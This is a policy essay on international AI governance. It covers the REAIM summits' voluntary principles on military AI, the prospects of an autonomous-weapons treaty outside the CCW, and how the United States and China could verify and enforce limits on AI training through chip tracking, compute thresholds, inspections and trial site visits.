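Supporters could delay the choice by having the General Assembly schedule negotiations for 2028, to begin only if the CCW failed to adopt a binding protocol. The expert group would then have a reason to finish a serious text, and Russia would know that its veto no longer decided the matter. But Russia, and perhaps the United States, might stop cooperating with the experts immediately.

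### Voluntary principles for military AI

Governments that dislike treaties have often pointed to voluntary principles as a quicker option. The Netherlands and South Korea started the main series of meetings on these principles, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). It covers all military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis and planning, not just autonomous weapons.

| REAIM summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
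|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

The Hague text called for responsible use of military AI in general terms. The Seoul text, a "blueprint for action", was somewhat more specific and mentioned human control over nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, countries including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility, clear lines of command and testing. The principles were non-binding, but by then neither of the two leading AI powers would endorse them.

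Great powers endorsed REAIM's non-binding texts when they were vague and stopped as they became more specific. This suggests that great powers don't refuse treaties only because treaties are binding, although relations between Washington and its allies had also worsened by 2026. The number of endorsing countries held up well without China in 2024 and fell sharply only once the United States stayed out. This could mean that many governments look to Washington before they commit themselves, but three summits with three different texts can't establish that.

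The series weakens the argument that rules should stay voluntary to keep the great powers involved. It also shows that some countries with serious armies will endorse principles on military AI without the United States, China or Russia. Britain, for example, endorsed them but resisted binding rules in Geneva nine months later.

### What a treaty made outside the CCW would test

A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated without the great powers would show whether the main obstacle to agreement was the consensus rule in the Geneva talks or the power of the states that used it, which the talks themselves cannot show. A new forum should quickly produce a text and attract a good number of members if the rule was the main obstacle. If the obstacle was those states' power, they would find other ways to obstruct the treaty. For example, the United States could warn its allies that joining would make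 it harder for their forces to fight alongside American ones. France and Germany's decisions on whether to join would be very informative, because both make advanced weapons and depend on the American alliance but have not rejected every kind of binding rule.

The membership would also show how much the treaty mattered. Austria and Panama would give up far less by accepting strict limits on autonomous weapons than Turkey, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine would. If none of those four joined, the treaty would look more like the ban on nuclear weapons than the ban on landmines. Even a few members that make armed drones would put the treaty to a real test, particularly if one later felt threatened and had to decide whether to stay.

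Whether the great powers must join is a separate question that would take longer to settle. The treaty's supporters would need to see the United States, Russia or China change their behavior without joining. For example, the Pentagon might write a rule into its own orders requiring a person to approve attacks on people, or companies in countries outside the treaty might stop selling drones that can hunt people on their own because too few countries would buy them. Bessent's remark that humans should be involved in military decisions suggests that Washington might accept such a limit if nobody called it a treaty obligation. However, it would be hard to credit the treaty unless the change came after it and went further than the Pentagon would have gone without it.

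Armies outside the treaty might instead gain a clear advantage from weapons that its members had given up. Other countries would then have good reason to stay away, and some members might leave. That would be strong evidence that a treaty on weapons this useful needs the great powers to join. If supporters wait for the expert group's report, no evidence either way can appear before 2028.

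## Whether rival powers could check and enforce an AI agreement

Even if the United States and China both wanted to limit AI, each would have to believe that the other was keeping the limits. A government can let inspectors in to show that it is complying, so fear of cheating alone does not explain why rivals sign so few arms agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the inspections are often the obstacle, because a country that opens its bases enough to prove it isn't cheating may also show its rival how to attack them.

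### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can build a weapon and another monitors that state. An agreement would save both the cost of an arms race, but it must meet two conditions. Under the transparency requirement, the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch a violation that cheating isn't worthwhile. Under the security requirement, inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

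An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 10 to the watched state, and getting caught is worth nothing. Running a secret weapons programme subtracts 1 from whatever the state ends up with, and has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next inspection. Success is worth 40. The state then gains by cheating unless inspectors have at least a 22% chance of catching an unfinished programme. Inspectors would need a 67% chance if success were worth 80, and they would also need a higher chance if the state could build the weapon faster.

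Now suppose the watched state's generals think any inspections with more than a 50% chance of catching a violation would expose too much. The two states can make a deal in the first case but not in this one.

Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough transparency for an agreement to work without inspectors. Otherwise, the two states need a level of inspection that satisfies them both. If inspections revealed only violations, rivals could always reach a deal by allowing more inspections, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspections can also expose other secrets. If a government believes that AI could give it a decisive lead, cheating becomes more tempting, so the agreement needs closer inspections, which expose more of those secrets.

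### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide.

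Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise of help against Germany.

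In the 1980s, the United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty instead used measures such as a sensor at a missile factory, which could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the other missiles made there.

The missile case is the most persuasive, because the same two rivals went from no deal to a deal as the inspections changed. But Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so governments sometimes exaggerate the danger of inspections. The Iraq case is less clear, because although Coe and Vaynman think safer inspections would have prevented the 2003 war, Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone.

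### What inspectors would check in AI

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how Washington and Beijing could check each other. They assume that both governments badly want an agreement and that any cheater would have a state's resources. The inspectors' main tasks would be to find the AI chips, check that nobody is using them for a large training run, and make sure that a model offered for testing is the one its developer really uses. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking the chips from the factory onwards and less on searching for secret data centres.

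| Method | When it could be ready | What the other side would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Now | Number and type of chips, layout of the site |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Now | Whatever the person knows, including other secrets |
| Limits on how fast groups of chips exchange data | Probably soon, with small changes to existing technology | What inspectors see on site, but no code |
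| Chips that report their own location | After work on chip security | Possibly only a rough location |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | One version in under two years | Whether the chip is doing its declared work |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Once both sides trust the same data centre | Code and data, but only inside that data centre |
| Testing models in a sealed computing environment | Simple versions soon, versions that resist a hostile state later | Test results, but not the model itself |

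The verification methods that are ready now mostly require inspectors on site, while those that reveal the least to a rival need further work. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, but they remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. This is reassuring technically, but Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that rivals will refuse the extra access.

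How much inspection a country refuses should depend on the site. A data centre that a private company runs for ordinary customers holds fewer military secrets than one on an army base, so governments should accept inspections there much more readily. For military sites, Barnett mentions a last resort: a government switches off its AI chips and lets the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no electricity. This would reveal little about what the chips had been doing, but the country would be unable to use them.

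Satellites could probably spot a large new data centre, much as spies could spot a battleship. What happens inside is harder to check, as in an aircraft factory, because permitted and forbidden uses of the same chips can look alike. The theory therefore supports a simple cap on new data centres, such as the one Continuations proposed.

The United States was easier to watch than the Soviet Union during the Cold War because its society was more open. This difference is smaller in AI, because the leading American companies guard their secrets and might resist inspections as strongly as the Chinese government would.

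A recent assessment shows what that resistance might look like. In October 2026 Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

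A neutral inspector between governments would work in roughly the same way, seeing everything it needed but reporting only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman list this among the ways to ease the trade-off, as long as both sides trust the inspector to be impartial and to keep their secrets. The CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gives China good reason to be suspicious.

### Why a limit on computing power loses force

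The longer countries wait for less intrusive methods, the less effective proposed limits on AI training become. These limits usually cap the number of computing operations, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they run. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same number of operations.

Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. California and New York use that number in their laws to identify frontier models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says a developer might stay at the frontier without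 ever exceeding that number in a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it.

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and that Anthropic has wanted regulators since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that depend on checking computing power. This is too pessimistic about the 2025 draft agreement, which would ban training runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOPs, though a lower limit would still only help temporarily.

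The best guide to how much time is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). It places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then estimates how much capability extra computing power adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Its central estimate is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

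Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, and a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴.

| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed for the same model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The model would fall within the limit after about two years and seven months. To keep the original safety margin, governments would have to cut the limit sixfold every year, along with the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. The 2025 draft starts with sixteen chips, which would shrink to fewer than three after a year and less than one after two, so governments would have to track single chips.

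The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta, and their estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At the fiftyfold rate, the treaty in the example would last about fourteen months. The estimates also describe progress at companies that were free to experiment, so restrictions on research like those in the 2025 draft might lower the rate. AI systems that do research themselves could raise it.

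Governments could limit models' capabilities instead of the computing power used to train them. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure ignores everything a model learns afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3.

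Anthropic would place outside evaluators inside each company and combine several measures, including tests of finished models and the share of research that AI does by itself. This would probably track the danger better than a count of operations, but it would require much deeper access, so it might work better for American companies than for two rival governments.

### Punishing a violation

Detecting violations deters cheating only if the other side responds. Coe and Vaynman's model includes sanctions, air strikes, covert action and a renewed arms build-up, and treats them all as ways to preserve the balance of power at some loss to the country using them. Strikes on data centres would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear-armed countries. The United States could cut off chips and China could cut off rare earths, but their most credible threat is to leave the agreement and resume the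 AI race. That threat works only if they catch violations early, because a government that found out a year late might be too far behind to catch up.

Governments may also be slow to act on what they know. The US think tank NIPP (2026), which is generally sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually hesitates to respond seriously to violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The 1987 missile treaty gives this some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not leave until 2019. If the computing power needed for a given AI model fell sixfold each year, it would fall almost 8,000-fold during a five-year delay like that one.

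An AI treaty could reduce the delay by stating the consequences in advance. For example, if one side refused an inspection for more than a month, the other could automatically suspend its own limits. Neither president would then have to publicly prove a violation before acting. The biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke had no such clause.

Other countries would be easier to pressure if the United States and China were each willing to restrain their own partners, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually were over nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls on chips also make checking easier, because they keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to admit inspectors.

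Research on treaties in general suggests that enforcement is worthwhile. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Most treaties had not achieved their aims, and only those on trade and finance consistently did. In other fields, including security, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make a treaty more effective.

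Past treaties with enforcement provisions are weaker evidence for AI than they may seem. Governments may accept enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case their intentions, rather than enforcement, would explain their compliance. Few treaties resemble a deal between two great powers over a technology both consider decisive. Still, an AI treaty could copy a useful feature of trade agreements by letting each member withdraw benefits, such as access to chips, from a member that breaks the rules.

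### The quickest useful trial

Companies could test part of the verification process without waiting for a treaty. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company record how it uses its chips, so that auditors can check how much computing power goes into making models more capable. They admit that simple records would not be reliable enough, but think extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. In their example, a company normally uses 66% of its computing power for this work and 20% under an agreement to slow down, so an error of that size would hardly matter.

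Some of the groundwork exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. A trial at those two companies could show within months whether the 6% is realistic, but not whether China and the United States would admit each other's inspectors.

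An exchange of visits would be the quickest way to test whether two rival powers could check an AI agreement. Each government would choose one commercial data centre and let a small team from the other country count the chips, install cameras and check a declared task. Afterwards, each government's security services would assess what the visitors had learned. The visits would not require a treaty, new chips or any limit on AI, and the two countries could arrange them through the dialogue they began in September 2026.

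There is a good precedent for rival powers checking an agreement. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Two years later, the governments agreed on new rules for checking compliance with a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty entered into force.

A successful first visit would prove little, because each government would pick a site with nothing to hide. The second visit would be more informative if the visitors chose the site from a list. If both governments accepted that, it would be much harder to argue that China, or the American companies, could never tolerate inspections. If either refused even the first visit, an agreement would have to rely on satellites and spies, or wait for inspection methods that reveal less about the sites.
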